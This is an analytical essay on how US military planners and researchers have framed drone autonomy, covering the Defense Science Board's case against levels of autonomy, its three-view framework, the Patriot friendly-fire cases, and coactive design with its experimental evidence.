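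In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the Air Force expected to reach milestones such as autonomous flight and automatic target engagement between 2015 and 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. These milestones describe what a computer does, but the Air Force also expected people to keep the ability to change the level of autonomy to suit the type or phase of a mission. It therefore did not assume that each aircraft would have one permanent level.

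Much of the interest in autonomy came from the cost of staff. *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013), a study for the research organisation MITRE Corporation, reviewed more than 100 planning documents from the armed services and other federal agencies and found that only 14 discussed autonomy at any length. Planners had expected unmanned vehicles to reduce the burden on troops, but each new type needed its own operators and logistics, and a single Predator drone needed four operators. They now hoped that more autonomy would let one person control several vehicles. Meanwhile, working groups spent years debating what autonomy meant and how to divide it into levels.

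### Dekker and Woods on substitution

The hope of needing fewer staff depends on the idea that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest. Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked that idea in a 2002 article, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title mocks the lists descended from Fitts. They argued that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A method for deciding only who does what, or how much, therefore misses the most important effects. They doubted that refining such methods would help and wanted designers to ask how people and automation could get along.

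Suppose a program picks out vehicles in a drone's video. The analyst no longer searches every frame, but has to check the program's alerts, learn what it tends to miss and decide when to go back to the raw video. Somebody also has to tell the troops how far to trust its reports. The new work may still take less time than the old, but planners can't calculate the savings just by subtracting the hours once spent searching.

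Woods later joined the Defense Science Board task force, whose conclusions have much in common with the article. In *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, the task force's co-chairs, Murphy and Shields (2012), listed consequences of unmanned systems, including new forms of data overload, gaps between responsibility and authority, and coordination problems that may require more people.

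### The Defense Science Board's argument

In March 2010 the Pentagon's head of acquisition asked the Defense Science Board to find opportunities for using autonomy more aggressively, and to deliver a roadmap for doing so. The task force's report, published in July 2012, is critical of roadmaps. According to its account, the services had spent heavily on defining autonomy and had repeatedly tried to turn ideas from the 1970s into development plans. Most of these efforts relied on popular versions of Sheridan's scale. (The task force attributed the scale to work for NASA, though the 1978 study was for the Office of Naval Research.)

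The task force thought readers had misunderstood a scale meant only to describe who was doing what at a given moment. They had wrongly inferred that autonomy means handing a complete task to a computer, that a vehicle operates at one level, and that the levels are separate steps of increasing difficulty. The last inference matters most for a roadmap because it makes the next level look like the next thing to build. But higher levels aren't always harder to engineer. Software that acts without approval doesn't need a display good enough for an operator to judge each proposal before approving it.

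A vehicle can be at several levels at once and can change levels during a mission, so an instruction to reach a certain level by a certain year has no clear meaning for the whole vehicle. Programme managers have to turn the instruction into something they can build and check, and the task force found that they turned it into lists of computer functions.

According to the task force, programmers who work from such a list neglect the operators' displays and also overlook functions that the mission depends on but nobody has specified. The finished system needs extra staff to fill the gaps, is vulnerable when something unforeseen happens, and is slow to adapt to new missions.

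The task force also objected that talk of rising levels encouraged commanders to imagine machines acting without limits and to treat the computer as a rival. It pointed out that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree, and that no soldier or sailor is fully autonomous either.

### A drone that loses its data link

In a hypothetical example of the steps, a drone watching the road ahead of an army patrol loses its data link and turns for home.

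| Function | While the link works | After the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Software follows the waypoints, and the operator can step in | Software alone |
| Choosing the route | Operator | Software follows a return route that the crew loaded before take-off |
| Aiming the camera | Operator picks a target, and software tracks it | Nobody can pick a new target |
| Interpreting the pictures | Analysts, as the video arrives | Nobody, until the recording reaches the base |
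| Noticing that the plan no longer fits | Operator and software | Software, for problems its programmers anticipated |
| Warning other people | Operator | Operator, who can only estimate the drone's position |

The aircraft's movements are now fully automatic, but calling the whole operation fully automatic would be misleading. Interpretation has stopped, and people still have to warn others, which has become harder.

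Suppose "automatic return after loss of link" was a milestone on the programme's roadmap, and the engineers met it. The drone does come home, but the milestone didn't require a display showing the operator where it should be by now or whether it was likely to have turned back. It also didn't cover telling the patrol that nobody is watching the road, keeping other aircraft out of the way, or updating the operator if the link returns. A crew on board would do most of this without being asked, which is why people can easily leave it off a list of functions.

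The extra manpower might be someone the unit assigns to track the drone's expected position on a map and telephone the people affected. The vulnerability appears if a storm has closed the home airfield, because the stored route then leads to a runway the drone can't use and the operator can't send it a new one. Later, a commander may want the drone to work in mountains where the link fails every few minutes. A rule that sends it home each time makes it useless there until somebody rewrites the software.

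Using levels does not make any of this inevitable, since a careful team could meet the same milestone and also build the display. The task force's claim concerns where people put their effort when a roadmap rewards them for delivering functions.

### Whether ALFUS escapes the objection

The Defense Science Board does not name ALFUS in the passages where it argues against levels, and several of its complaints fit ALFUS badly. ALFUS scores subtasks separately and rates the mission and its surroundings. Huang and colleagues also expected a vehicle's ratings to vary during a mission, although they had not decided how to handle the difference between a nominal level and the level at a given moment. Other researchers had already stopped giving each vehicle a single level. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes an experimental system for supervising drones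 that had separate levels for four of the operator's tasks: allocation, route planning, image analysis and weapon control.

ALFUS is more open to the criticism that levels direct attention to the machine. Huang and colleagues decided that the level should reflect the machine's share of the work, even where people take part throughout, and human intervention lowers the score. An operator who repeatedly intervenes to exploit new opportunities would improve the mission but lower the vehicle's score. In the drone example, the time people spend interacting with the aircraft falls to zero when the link fails. By that measure alone, the aircraft becomes more independent just as the patrol loses its lookout.

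Huang and colleagues let each mission's goals determine the standards of performance, and wondered whether the "performer" might need a fourth axis. ALFUS thus describes a vehicle's situation much better than a single number does. A programme that used ALFUS to set targets could still neglect the operator, particularly if managers aimed for a higher independence score.

### The evidence for the causal claim

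The Defense Science Board task force was well placed to see how the services used levels. It heard 24 briefings, including three on service roadmaps or long-range plans and six from defence contractors. Briefings can show how planners think, but not what would have happened under a different method. Finding that out would require comparing programmes that planned by levels with similar ones that didn't, on staffing, failures and the time they took to adapt to new missions. The task force cited no such comparison in its case against levels.

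It would also have had trouble making one. The task force called for a formal measure of brittleness, and Murphy and Shields asked for new ways to quantify resilience and the burden of coordination. Without such measures, calling a system "brittle" was a judgement by experienced people who had seen or heard about it.

Besides wartime haste, the task force's report contains other explanations for these faults. Engineers had designed drones to do a crewed aircraft's work, with operators controlling them from the ground over a communications link. The task force thought this often led to cumbersome controls and brittle operations. The department bought vehicles and sensors separately from the systems that processed their data, and its acquisition milestones were mostly about hardware. Any of these could leave troops with aircraft that did not fully meet their needs.

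Roadmaps written from 2007 onwards also can't explain the original design of drones such as the Predator, which were already flying, though they may have influenced upgrades and research. Grabowski and Rajkowski found that until 2011 military planners mostly treated autonomy as a general quality of unmanned vehicles and concentrated on the vehicles themselves. By then, such drones had long been in routine use.

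The claim is more plausible for research. The task force found that research had concentrated on navigation, with little progress in perception, planning, human–robot interaction or coordinating several vehicles. One would expect this if planners thought mainly about the vehicle, but navigation may also have come first because it was easier and everyone needed it.

Robin Murphy, one of the task force's co-chairs, later described the response to an apartment building collapse in Surfside, Florida, in *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*. Emergency squads made about 600 drone flights there. They passed over a model with the most advanced autonomous obstacle avoidance and chose reliable, general-purpose drones that were easy to carry and recharge. Flying the drones was easy, but processing the data and distributing it quickly was hard. The squads' choice supports the view that a more sophisticated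 function doesn't necessarily make a better system. However, it doesn't show that anyone designed the rejected drone from a scale of levels, and Murphy used the case to support a framework she had helped to create.

The task force wanted more autonomy, and complained that the services were neglecting proven functions such as automatic landing and return to base. It objected to the method of planning, but was less consistent about whether the scale itself was at fault. In its executive summary, it blamed the taxonomies for implying that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission, while in its technical chapter it blamed people for misreading Sheridan. If misreading was the problem, clearer instructions might have been enough, but the task force preferred to drop levels altogether and proposed a reference framework in their place.

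### The Patriot cases

The most serious harm the Defense Science Board mentioned was death by friendly fire, and it attributed some of these deaths to new kinds of failure in more autonomous systems. Its references point to studies of the Patriot, including one by John Hawley and Anna Mares. The Patriot is a ground-based air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them as aircraft or types of missile, and can engage them with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 in April, killing its pilot.

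The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and its crew fired in self-defence. The British board of inquiry found several contributory causes. The criteria for classifying such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and the crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and there were weaknesses in the rules of engagement and the control of airspace. The board also listed "autonomous" operation, by which it meant that the battery was isolated and lacked the communications to share its headquarters' picture of the sky. The F/A-18 was shot down after a similar error, in which the Patriot system mistook it for a ballistic missile.

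In 2005, a separate task force of the same board reported on the Patriot's performance. It found that the equipment for distinguishing friend from foe had performed poorly and that air defence units lacked shared information. It also criticised how the Patriot was meant to work. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust its software. This suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the crews faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

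These findings strongly support designing the crew, displays, communications and software together. The 2005 task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. The findings offer little support for the claim about roadmaps, because the Patriot entered service in the 1980s, well before Clough's levels or ALFUS.

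## From 2012: a reference framework to replace levels

The Defense Science Board task force advised the Department of Defense to drop levels of autonomy and proposed a reference framework for programme managers to use instead. Every system was meant to be examined from three views, first by its designers and again by officials before they approved it. The echelon view covers the people each function serves, the timeline view covers the phases of a mission, and the trade-space view covers the drawbacks that a gain in autonomy can create elsewhere. None of the views produces a grade. The task force called the framework a "candidate" and expected the department to refine it.

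Every drone design divides mental work, such as planning a route or interpreting a picture, between people and software. According to the task force, designers often chose this division without examining how it would affect users or the cost of buying, maintaining and staffing the system. The task force wanted programmes to state these choices in their requirements, designs and reviews.

### The echelon view

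An echelon is a tier in a chain of command. The Defense Science Board distinguished three kinds of user by how much each of them controls:

| User | Responsibilities | What software might do |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or sensor operator | Moving the vehicle, working its sensors, keeping up communications, checking its condition | Turn waypoints into a flight path, keep a camera on a target |
| Section or team leader | Planning and replanning the mission, coordinating several vehicles | Propose courses of action, detect failures, coordinate with companion vehicles |
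| Mission commander | Understanding the wider situation, choosing among plans, preparing for contingencies | Assign aircraft to targets, pick out the relevant parts of incoming data |

In 2012 most of the autonomy in use served the vehicle operator. Commanders' staffs often matched aircraft to targets largely by hand, with dozens of each to consider and several possible loads of sensors and weapons for each aircraft. The task force thought planning software was well suited to this problem. A programme that graded only its vehicles could easily miss this opportunity, because a better planning tool for the commander doesn't change any vehicle's level.

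Designers can also use this view to trace how a function built for one user affects the others. Suppose new software lets a drone operator follow three vehicles at once instead of one. The team leader would then have three tracks to compare with the plan, and the commander may receive requests for two more drones. The task force expected coordination between echelons to become more important as individual roles gained autonomy.

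It also used the view to find work that people still did by hand, which it considered a promising place to add autonomy. This makes the view less neutral than it looks. A commander's staff may learn the state of the battle by assigning the aircraft themselves, much as Bainbridge's plant operators learned by acting on the plant. Designers would need the trade-space view to consider what the staff might lose if that task were automated.

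### The timeline view

The Defense Science Board divided a typical drone mission into a start, a main phase and an end, with different uses for autonomy in each. Before take-off, software can plan the path and prepare for contingencies, and people can set limits on what the drone may do without approval. During the flight, the software can follow waypoints and watch for failed actions or changes that make part of the plan obsolete. At the end, it can begin processing the recordings, fly the drone home and land it.

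Most programmes had concentrated on the uneventful part of the flight, when the drone follows its planned route. The task force saw more to gain from helping people adapt to new targets, bad weather or damage. It expected people and software to exchange roles and initiative repeatedly during a mission.

For example, a drone might be following a road ahead of a patrol when the weather worsens. The software detects the change first and proposes a shorter route. The team leader accepts because the patrol has already crossed the first bridge, and the operator takes control of the camera to inspect the second. A designer has to plan each of these exchanges, including how the team leader learns about the proposal and what the drone does if nobody replies.

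### The trade-space view

The task force compared autonomy to a balloon. More autonomy expands what a system can do, but five trade-offs can burst the balloon or limit its growth if designers neglect them.

| Trade-off | What designers must balance | Benefit | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Optimal performance and resilience | More precise results in well-understood situations | Brittleness |
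| Plans | Efficiency and thoroughness | Balanced use of computing resources | Commitment to a wrong plan, or difficulty revising it |
| Impact | Centralized and distributed action | Actions that suit the echelon taking them | Costly coordination |
| Perspectives | Local and global views | A balance between the area covered and the detail seen | Data overload and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | Trust, because people manage risk according to goals and context | Breakdowns in collaboration |

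The Defense Science Board appears to have swapped the descriptions of "impact" and "perspectives" in an introductory list. The definitions above follow its table and detailed discussion, which agree with each other.

*Fitness* concerns how closely a system should match the conditions its designers expect. The task force argued that success can make a closely matched system more brittle. Commanders who receive a more capable system set more ambitious goals and run it near its new limits, which leaves less slack for surprises. Its example was the demand for surveillance drones, which had grown from an expected 20 orbits, or continuous patrols, to 85. As a result, the task force said, it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one combat air patrol. The warning signs are occasional surprising breakdowns, higher staffing or training costs than promised, and a gradual rise in the costs of complexity.

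These figures show that drones needed a lot of people, but not that brittleness was the reason. Quadrupling the number of patrols would increase the total staff even if every drone were perfectly resilient. We can't connect the 170 people to overstretched designs without knowing how many people a patrol took before demand rose, which the task force did not give alongside the other figures.

*Plans* involve a choice between acting quickly on what is already known and checking whether it is still true. A planner saves computation by relying on assumptions, but these can keep it from detecting that the situation has changed. Even if the operator notices the change, the software may not search widely enough to find a useful alternative. For example, a crew might steer around a storm and into airspace reserved for artillery. The task force's warning signs include missing early indications of trouble,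 continuing with a plan that doesn't fit, and improvising a new one that overlooks important constraints. The task force wanted software that could recognise a plan's purpose and devote more computing to the problem when progress stalled.

The *impact* trade-off is about where to place decisions and resources. A drone on a stealth mission may need to decide more for itself, since radio traffic could reveal it, while a commander who wants several drones to arrive together has reason to direct them centrally. Distributing decisions can require extra staff to coordinate them. Operators can also lose track of scattered vehicles and so miss the side effects of their own actions. Too much central control leads to micromanagement. The task force listed both mistrust and over-trust of distributed control as warning signs, because commanders who mistrust it underuse their drones and those who trust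 it too much are caught by surprise.

*Perspectives* matter because a close view of one place can distract people from the wider scene. An analyst watching a single courtyard may not notice traffic disappearing from the surrounding streets. Without displays that connect the two views, people have to work out slowly, and often wrongly, what they could have seen at a glance. The Defense Science Board reported that the growth in Predator data had required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

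The increase in analysts is reasonable evidence of a heavier workload, but the 5% is harder to interpret. If an analyst watches ten hours of empty road and sends a patrol the two minutes that show someone digging, the patrol rightly receives almost none of the data. A better measure would be how much of the information soldiers needed reached them in time.

*Responsibility* covers how people and software divide goals between them, both immediate ones, such as keeping the aircraft steady, and longer-term ones, such as protecting the patrol. If people can trust the drone with the immediate goals, they can attend to the mission. Signs of a poor division include avoidable friendly-fire deaths, failures that investigators put down to human error, and units that shift risk or blame to one another. Groups responsible for keeping the drone within safe limits may also trust it too much or too little.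 The task force claimed that making the Predator responsible for its own take-offs and landings could cut its operating costs by 30%, but showed no calculation.

The trade-space view was supposed to help people trace symptoms to their causes, but that will often be difficult because different problems can produce the same symptom. High staffing could mean that a design is brittle, that distributed control needs a lot of coordination, or that analysts have too much data, and each would need a different remedy.

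### Automatic take-off and landing

The Predator's take-offs and landings make a good test case for the three views because the technology to automate them already existed.

At the lowest echelon, the pilot would lose two tasks and the skills they require, which might shorten training. The Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member and the Army took three, although the task force did not say whether landing skills explained any of the difference. The team leader would still have to fit the drone's arrival around other traffic, and people at the airfield would need to know when it was coming. The mission commander would gain some spare pilots and might use them for extra patrols, which could bring back the overstretch described under fitness.

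On the timeline, the automation works briefly at the start of the mission and again many hours later. If a crosswind, damage or a blocked runway prevents the automation from landing the drone, a pilot who has not landed an aircraft for months may have to do so in difficult conditions. Designers therefore need to decide before the flight where the drone can divert, when it should abandon an approach, and who can take over.

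The task force also warned against assuming that one person could manage several drones just as an air traffic controller handles many flights. The controller's flights each have a pilot on board to deal with emergencies, a job that falls to the operator when the aircraft is a drone. In one research programme a single operator had controlled four aircraft under normal conditions, but such programmes had not explored what happened when a vehicle failed badly or the situation suddenly changed.

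The five trade-offs add more specific questions:

- **Fitness:** Does landing precisely on a surveyed runway make the system less able to use a rough strip?
- **Plans:** How long should the drone keep checking the runway after it begins its approach?
- **Impact:** Can the airfield send it away, or only the distant pilot?
- **Perspectives:** Can that person see both the runway and the surrounding traffic?
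- **Responsibility:** Who answers for a crash if the software was flying and the pilot could have stopped it?

A sensible design might make automatic landing the normal method at airfields where engineers have tested it, let staff at the base send an aircraft away, and keep a few pilots in practice in case it fails. But these pilots would use up part of the savings. The task force recognised that the services could eliminate backup staff only if they trusted the automation. The 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to the savings from a particular design until someone has decided how many backup pilots it needs.

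### What the Pentagon did with the framework

The Defense Science Board wanted officials to use the framework when approving programmes and planning tests. In the later documents, it appears more often as background for research planning. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing for the group that coordinated the Pentagon's autonomy research, put the department's funding for the field at $149 million in the president's budget for that fiscal year. An early slide repeated the advice to adopt the three views. The rest of the briefing divided research into four areas: machine perception and reasoning, interaction between people and machines, teams of machines, and testing.

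These categories suit the management of laboratories and cover some of the task force's concerns. One goal was a graceful handover of tasks and decisions, with people and machines adjusting their authority to suit the mission. But the portfolio didn't show which echelon a project served or what burdens it might create elsewhere. There was also some tension between the opening slide, which said that neither people nor machines were truly autonomous, and a long-term goal of gathering evidence from the design, integration and testing of a "fully autonomous system". Two years later, Schuette's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* repeated the framework slide and kept the same four research areas.

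Husar and Stracener (2015), at Southern Methodist University, took up the task force's invitation to develop the framework. They observed that the department's tools for assessing autonomy were inconsistent and offered a contribution to the three-part replacement. Their work shows that the proposal attracted some academic interest, but not that any programme used the result.

When the Defense Science Board (2016) returned to the subject, it concentrated instead on trust and on adopting autonomy faster. It sorted the underlying technologies into four groups: sensing, thinking and deciding, acting, and teaming. In its first recommendation, the board called for "a framework for analyzing and assigning functions and tasks" across teams of people and machines, but did not mention the three views. It credited the 2012 study with recognising that command and control of autonomous systems was important,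 but noted that the earlier task force had not solved the problem.

The Defense Science Board also defined autonomy more strictly in its 2016 study than in its 2012 report. In 2012 it counted any capability that people delegated to a machine as autonomous. The 2016 definition required a system to compose and choose among courses of action itself, and classed one that only followed fixed rules as automated. The word "autonomous" can therefore refer to quite different machines in the two reports.

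In weapons policy, too, the Pentagon still found graded categories useful. A directive of November 2012, four months after the task force's report, distinguishes weapons that engage only targets a person has selected, weapons that a person supervises and can stop, and weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. Officials use these classes to decide how much review a weapon needs, not to plan its development, so the directive doesn't contradict the advice against roadmaps.

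The Air Force's reports resemble the framework more in their aims than in their structure. Endsley (2015), then the service's chief scientist, still wrote about "increased levels of autonomy" in *Autonomous Horizons*, though the phrase may mean only more autonomy. Her successor, Zacharias (2019), offered "a general framework" to researchers in a report also titled *Autonomous Horizons*, whereas the task force had written mainly for people who buy and design systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Zacharias wanted the service to stop thinking mainly about individual aircraft and described its equipment by how it connects. This agrees with the task force's objection to planning around vehicles, but it isn't evidence that the Air Force adopted the three views.

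In 2012 the task force called the effort to define autonomy a waste of time and money, but by 2022 the arguments over definitions had resumed. That year *Beyond Pixie Dust*, from the Mitchell Institute, an American aerospace think tank, found that the Pentagon's categories of unmanned aircraft did not address autonomous capabilities and that ALFUS was not specific to aircraft. It called for a new Air Force framework and proposed a definition of autonomy that implies some machine learning. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the institute's concern that, without common definitions, engineers and the people writing requirements would work at cross-purposes. None of these documents establishes whether US defence programmes in 2025 and 2026 used levels, the task force's framework or neither.

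### A checklist without a test

Unlike the four-stage model of 2000, the 2012 framework has no procedure for choosing a design. The task force did not specify an order for the views, a way to score the trade-offs or a rule for deciding when a design is balanced enough. In the landing example, two teams could answer every question honestly and still disagree about whether to keep two backup pilots or twenty.

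The Defense Science Board knew the work was unfinished. It recommended turning its principles into questions for designers to apply from the beginning of a project. It published a checklist, which can still be valuable. For example, an official could refuse to approve a drone until its designers had explained who would land it if the software failed. The designers could meet a milestone for automatic landing without answering that question.

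The warning signs are less useful at that stage because most of them, such as underuse, surprising breakdowns and units blaming one another, appear only after people have started using the system. To learn some of this earlier, the task force suggested having a person operate a stand-in for the machine, so that crews could train and refine their procedures before the real system was available. A commander might discover during such an exercise that automatic landing had left nobody in charge of the runway.

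The framework also keeps more of the older methods than the recommendation to abandon levels suggests. Designers still allocate functions, but they do so for several users and phases, and they look for side effects. This answers part of Dekker and Woods's criticism of methods that decide only who does what. The framework helps less with functions that people and software perform together, since marking a function as "shared" doesn't explain what each needs from the other. The task force itself still used the old vocabulary, writing in its chapter on acquisition that testing would have to change "as the level of autonomy increases".

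The task force's Predator examples illustrate the framework but do not test it, because the task force already knew what had gone wrong when it sorted the problems into trade-offs. Murphy later used the framework's ideas to explain robots in disaster relief, also in retrospect. Neither Bornstein nor Schuette reported a trial of the framework.

A fair trial would give the same mission to several design teams, some using the framework and others using levels or the four-stage model. Independent crews would then test the designs in a simulator, including during failures that the designers had not been told to expect. Even without an agreed measure of brittleness, researchers could compare how many people each design needed, how often crews recovered and how long recovery took. They should also record the time spent on design, because any method that makes engineers think longer about operators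 might produce a better system.

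## From 2013: design based on interdependence

Designers who mark a function as "shared" still have to work out what the person and the machine need from each other while they share it. To address that question, researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and Delft University of Technology developed coactive design, a method based on interdependence, which includes both the help each party needs from the other and help that would merely be useful. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) presented the idea at a conference in *Coactive design*, and by 2014 the group had turned it into a full procedure. Between 2010 and 2014, the Defense Science Board's 2012 report prompted some of the group's members to join David Woods in a broader criticism of the notion of an autonomous system.

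### The seven myths

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, listed seven beliefs that they thought led designers into trouble:

1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development roadmaps.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
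5. A fully autonomous machine no longer needs to collaborate with people.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human effort.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Woods had sat on the Defense Science Board task force, so the article's agreement with the task force's report is not independent support. The argument against the sixth belief also repeats what he and Dekker had written about substitution in 2002. The article's most useful addition is its discussion of the first two beliefs.

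"Autonomy" has two everyday senses. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A machine can have one without the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do a good deal by themselves, but a failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues described a different problem for each combination:

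| | Low self-directedness | High self-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| **Low self-sufficiency** | Burden: people have to direct most of the work | Over-trust: the machine acts freely in situations it can't handle |
| **High self-sufficiency** | Under-reliance: people hold back a machine that could do the job | Opacity: the machine is competent, but people can't tell what it is doing or will do next |

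They advised designers to increase the two qualities together while making the machine easier to understand. Other researchers make a similar distinction in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, which finds that many definitions of autonomy pair a robot's capability with its reliance on a relationship with a human partner.

Self-sufficiency and self-directedness are hard to represent on a single scale of autonomy. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) considers a computer that can do every part of a task but does each part only when a person asks. The computer is at level 6 of 10 on the paper's adapted version of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, although it is fully self-sufficient and has no self-directedness.

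### Why the group rejected ordered levels

Bradshaw and colleagues gave seven reasons for rejecting levels, most of them developed from the 2011 article. One is that the levels have no consistent order. Choosing an option isn't always a more powerful role than drawing up the list, because a computer that draws up the list can leave things out, and a person with no other source of information won't know what is missing.

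Levels also mix work on the task, such as selecting an option, with ways of working together, such as approving a choice or reporting the result. A designer who moves a system up the scale may therefore remove some of the communication between person and computer, as well as some of the person's work, even though a higher level appears to mean only that the computer does more.

A third reason is that autonomy depends on the task. Johnson and colleagues used the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars. A car could be fully autonomous on the course but unable to fetch groceries. A car that could follow a road but not cope with traffic would also count as fully autonomous if someone defined its task as driving on an empty road. This objection applies to how people later used the scale, since Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that Sheridan and Verplank had applied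 each level to one elementary step.

The remaining reasons are that levels encourage designers to treat simultaneous activities as a sequence, don't deal with teamwork, aren't centred on people and give designers too little guidance. The criticism that levels aren't centred on people is unfair to the four-stage model, whose primary criteria all concern effects on the operator. The criticism about guidance is stronger. According to Johnson and colleagues, a designer using that model has to build one version, try it, build another and compare them. They thought designers could predict more of the effects by analysing interdependence.

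### Required and optional help

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) presented the full method. The method begins with capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources needed to do an activity competently alone. A robot fetching a drink needs to know where the refrigerator is, be able to open it, and have enough battery charge. If it lacks any of these, it depends on somebody or something else.

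A dependency is "hard" if the work can't proceed without help, and "soft" if the performer could manage alone but would do better with help. People often give each other soft help, such as by mentioning that they are running late or that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspected that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle soft dependencies. Designers can easily miss these when they only ask who should do each task.

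Help can also create new needs. A blind person who relies on a guide dog for navigation then needs a way to control where the dog goes. The same thing happens when engineers add a function to a robot, so they have to repeat the analysis as the design changes.

People and machines that work together need observability, predictability and directability. Observability means each can see the relevant parts of the other's condition, knowledge and surroundings. Predictability means each can foresee the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence the other by a command, a suggestion or a warning. Because all three apply in both directions, a robot may need to observe its operator too. The aim is to provide enough of each without excess, since too much information can hinder an operator as much as too little.

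### Interdependence analysis for a blocked doorway

The group's main tool is a table that designers fill in as follows:

1. Break the task into subtasks, and list the capacities each one requires, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding or acting.
2. List the possible arrangements. In one, the robot performs the work and the operator supports it, while another reverses the roles.
3. Rate each performer's capacity to do the work and each supporter's capacity to help.
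4. Look for places where one party can supply what another lacks, back up an unreliable performer, or make the work more efficient.
5. Choose which of these relationships to support, and write down what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.

The ratings use four colours, whose meaning depends on the role:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
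| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help if the work is to succeed |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Suppose a robot has to clear debris from a doorway while its operator watches from a distance over a slow link. These illustrative ratings cover the arrangement in which the robot performs:

| Capacity needed | Robot performs | Operator supports | What the interface must provide |
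|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the debris | Yellow: sometimes mistakes the door frame for a plank | Yellow: can correct mistakes | A picture with the robot's labels, a signal when it is unsure, and a way to change a label |
| Choose a piece that is safe to remove | Orange: knows what it can reach, but not whether the pile will shift | Orange: must make or approve the choice | A display of the pieces within reach, a preview of the next move, and a pause for the operator's decision |
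| Grip the piece | Yellow: sometimes loses its hold | Yellow: can check the grip and adjust the hand | A view of the hand from any side, a preview of the grip, and controls for moving the hand or trying again |
| Keep its balance while lifting | Green | Red: the link is too slow | Nothing for the balancing itself |
| Carry the piece away | Green | Green: may know a shorter route | The planned route, and a way to change it |

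A full analysis would add two columns for the operator as performer. For example, the operator could recognise debris well, but only if the robot sent pictures, so the robot's support would be coloured orange.

The table also shows where to spend development time and money. The operator can't help with balance, so the robot's balancing software has to be very good. But an operator can identify a plank at a glance, so engineers might reasonably leave recognition to the operator instead of spending months on better software.

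If the robot picks a piece and removes it once the operator approves, a designer might place it at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. That level describes the second row well, but not the balancing, which nobody has time to approve, or the grip, which the robot can attempt alone but may get wrong. Giving each row its own level would separate these cases, but engineers still couldn't learn from the grip's level that the operator needs to see behind the robot's hand.

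The analysis doesn't settle how to meet the requirements. A second camera could provide the view of the hand, or a computer model that the operator can rotate. Johnson and colleagues said that choosing such mechanisms would probably remain "more of an art than a science". Designers still have to build and try what they choose, which was the group's complaint about the four-stage model, but the analysis gives them a more specific list of things to check.

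### The block-moving experiment

The group tested its main worry about autonomy in a computer game. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, had 24 people at the Delft university each work with a software partner to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The two players couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room it was in. Every participant played under four conditions:

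- **Condition 1:** the person directed every small action, such as entering a room or picking up a block.
- **Condition 2:** one command covered several of these actions.
- **Condition 3:** the person could tell the software to find a colour, and the software chose which rooms to search.
- **Condition 4:** the software did everything after a single command to achieve the goal.

The experimenters ranked the conditions partly by Sheridan and Verplank's levels. The levels did little to distinguish the first two conditions, so the experimenters also considered how long a person could ignore the software before it stopped being productive.

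The software did its assigned work without error, but it reported only when it had finished. The experimenters deliberately left out any other help with coordination. They expected the partner to become less of a burden but harder to follow as its autonomy increased, and the participants' rankings strongly confirmed both predictions. The test statistics were 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for awareness of what the partner was doing, against a significance threshold of 7.8.

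The results for performance were weaker. Average completion times improved and then got worse at the highest autonomy, as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues pointed out that 83% of participants were not at their fastest in condition 4. If all four conditions were equally fast, the expected figure would be 75%, which is only two fewer of the 24 participants.

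The errors show more clearly what went wrong. In condition 4, the two players more often held blocks of the same colour, which wasted effort, and the software blocked the person's way into rooms far more often. Participants lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, including five in condition 4 and three in condition 1. These problems are consistent with people being unable to tell what their partner was doing. However, a duplicated trip added only about 30 seconds, while completion times varied by about 160 seconds between games, so the errors were unlikely to be detectable in the completion times.

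Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues' *RT4T*, a later account of the same experiment, reports that 63% of participants thought condition 3 had produced the best performance, and only 17% chose condition 4. Participants also preferred to play condition 3 again. Some said they could anticipate the software or still had control.

People don't always want to keep control, though. In an experiment on manufacturing work, Gombolay (2014) found that workers preferred to let a robot assign the tasks, and that the robot was better at it. They seemed to care more about belonging to an efficient team than about having a say in the schedule. The results are compatible if people judge autonomy by whether it helps, since the software in condition 4 kept getting in its partner's way.

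The block-moving experiment supports a warning against adding autonomy without coordination, but it didn't test the remedy, because no condition combined high autonomy with good information about the partner. Harbers and colleagues later used the same game to study communication and found it had no significant effect on how efficiently teams finished, possibly because the task was too simple.

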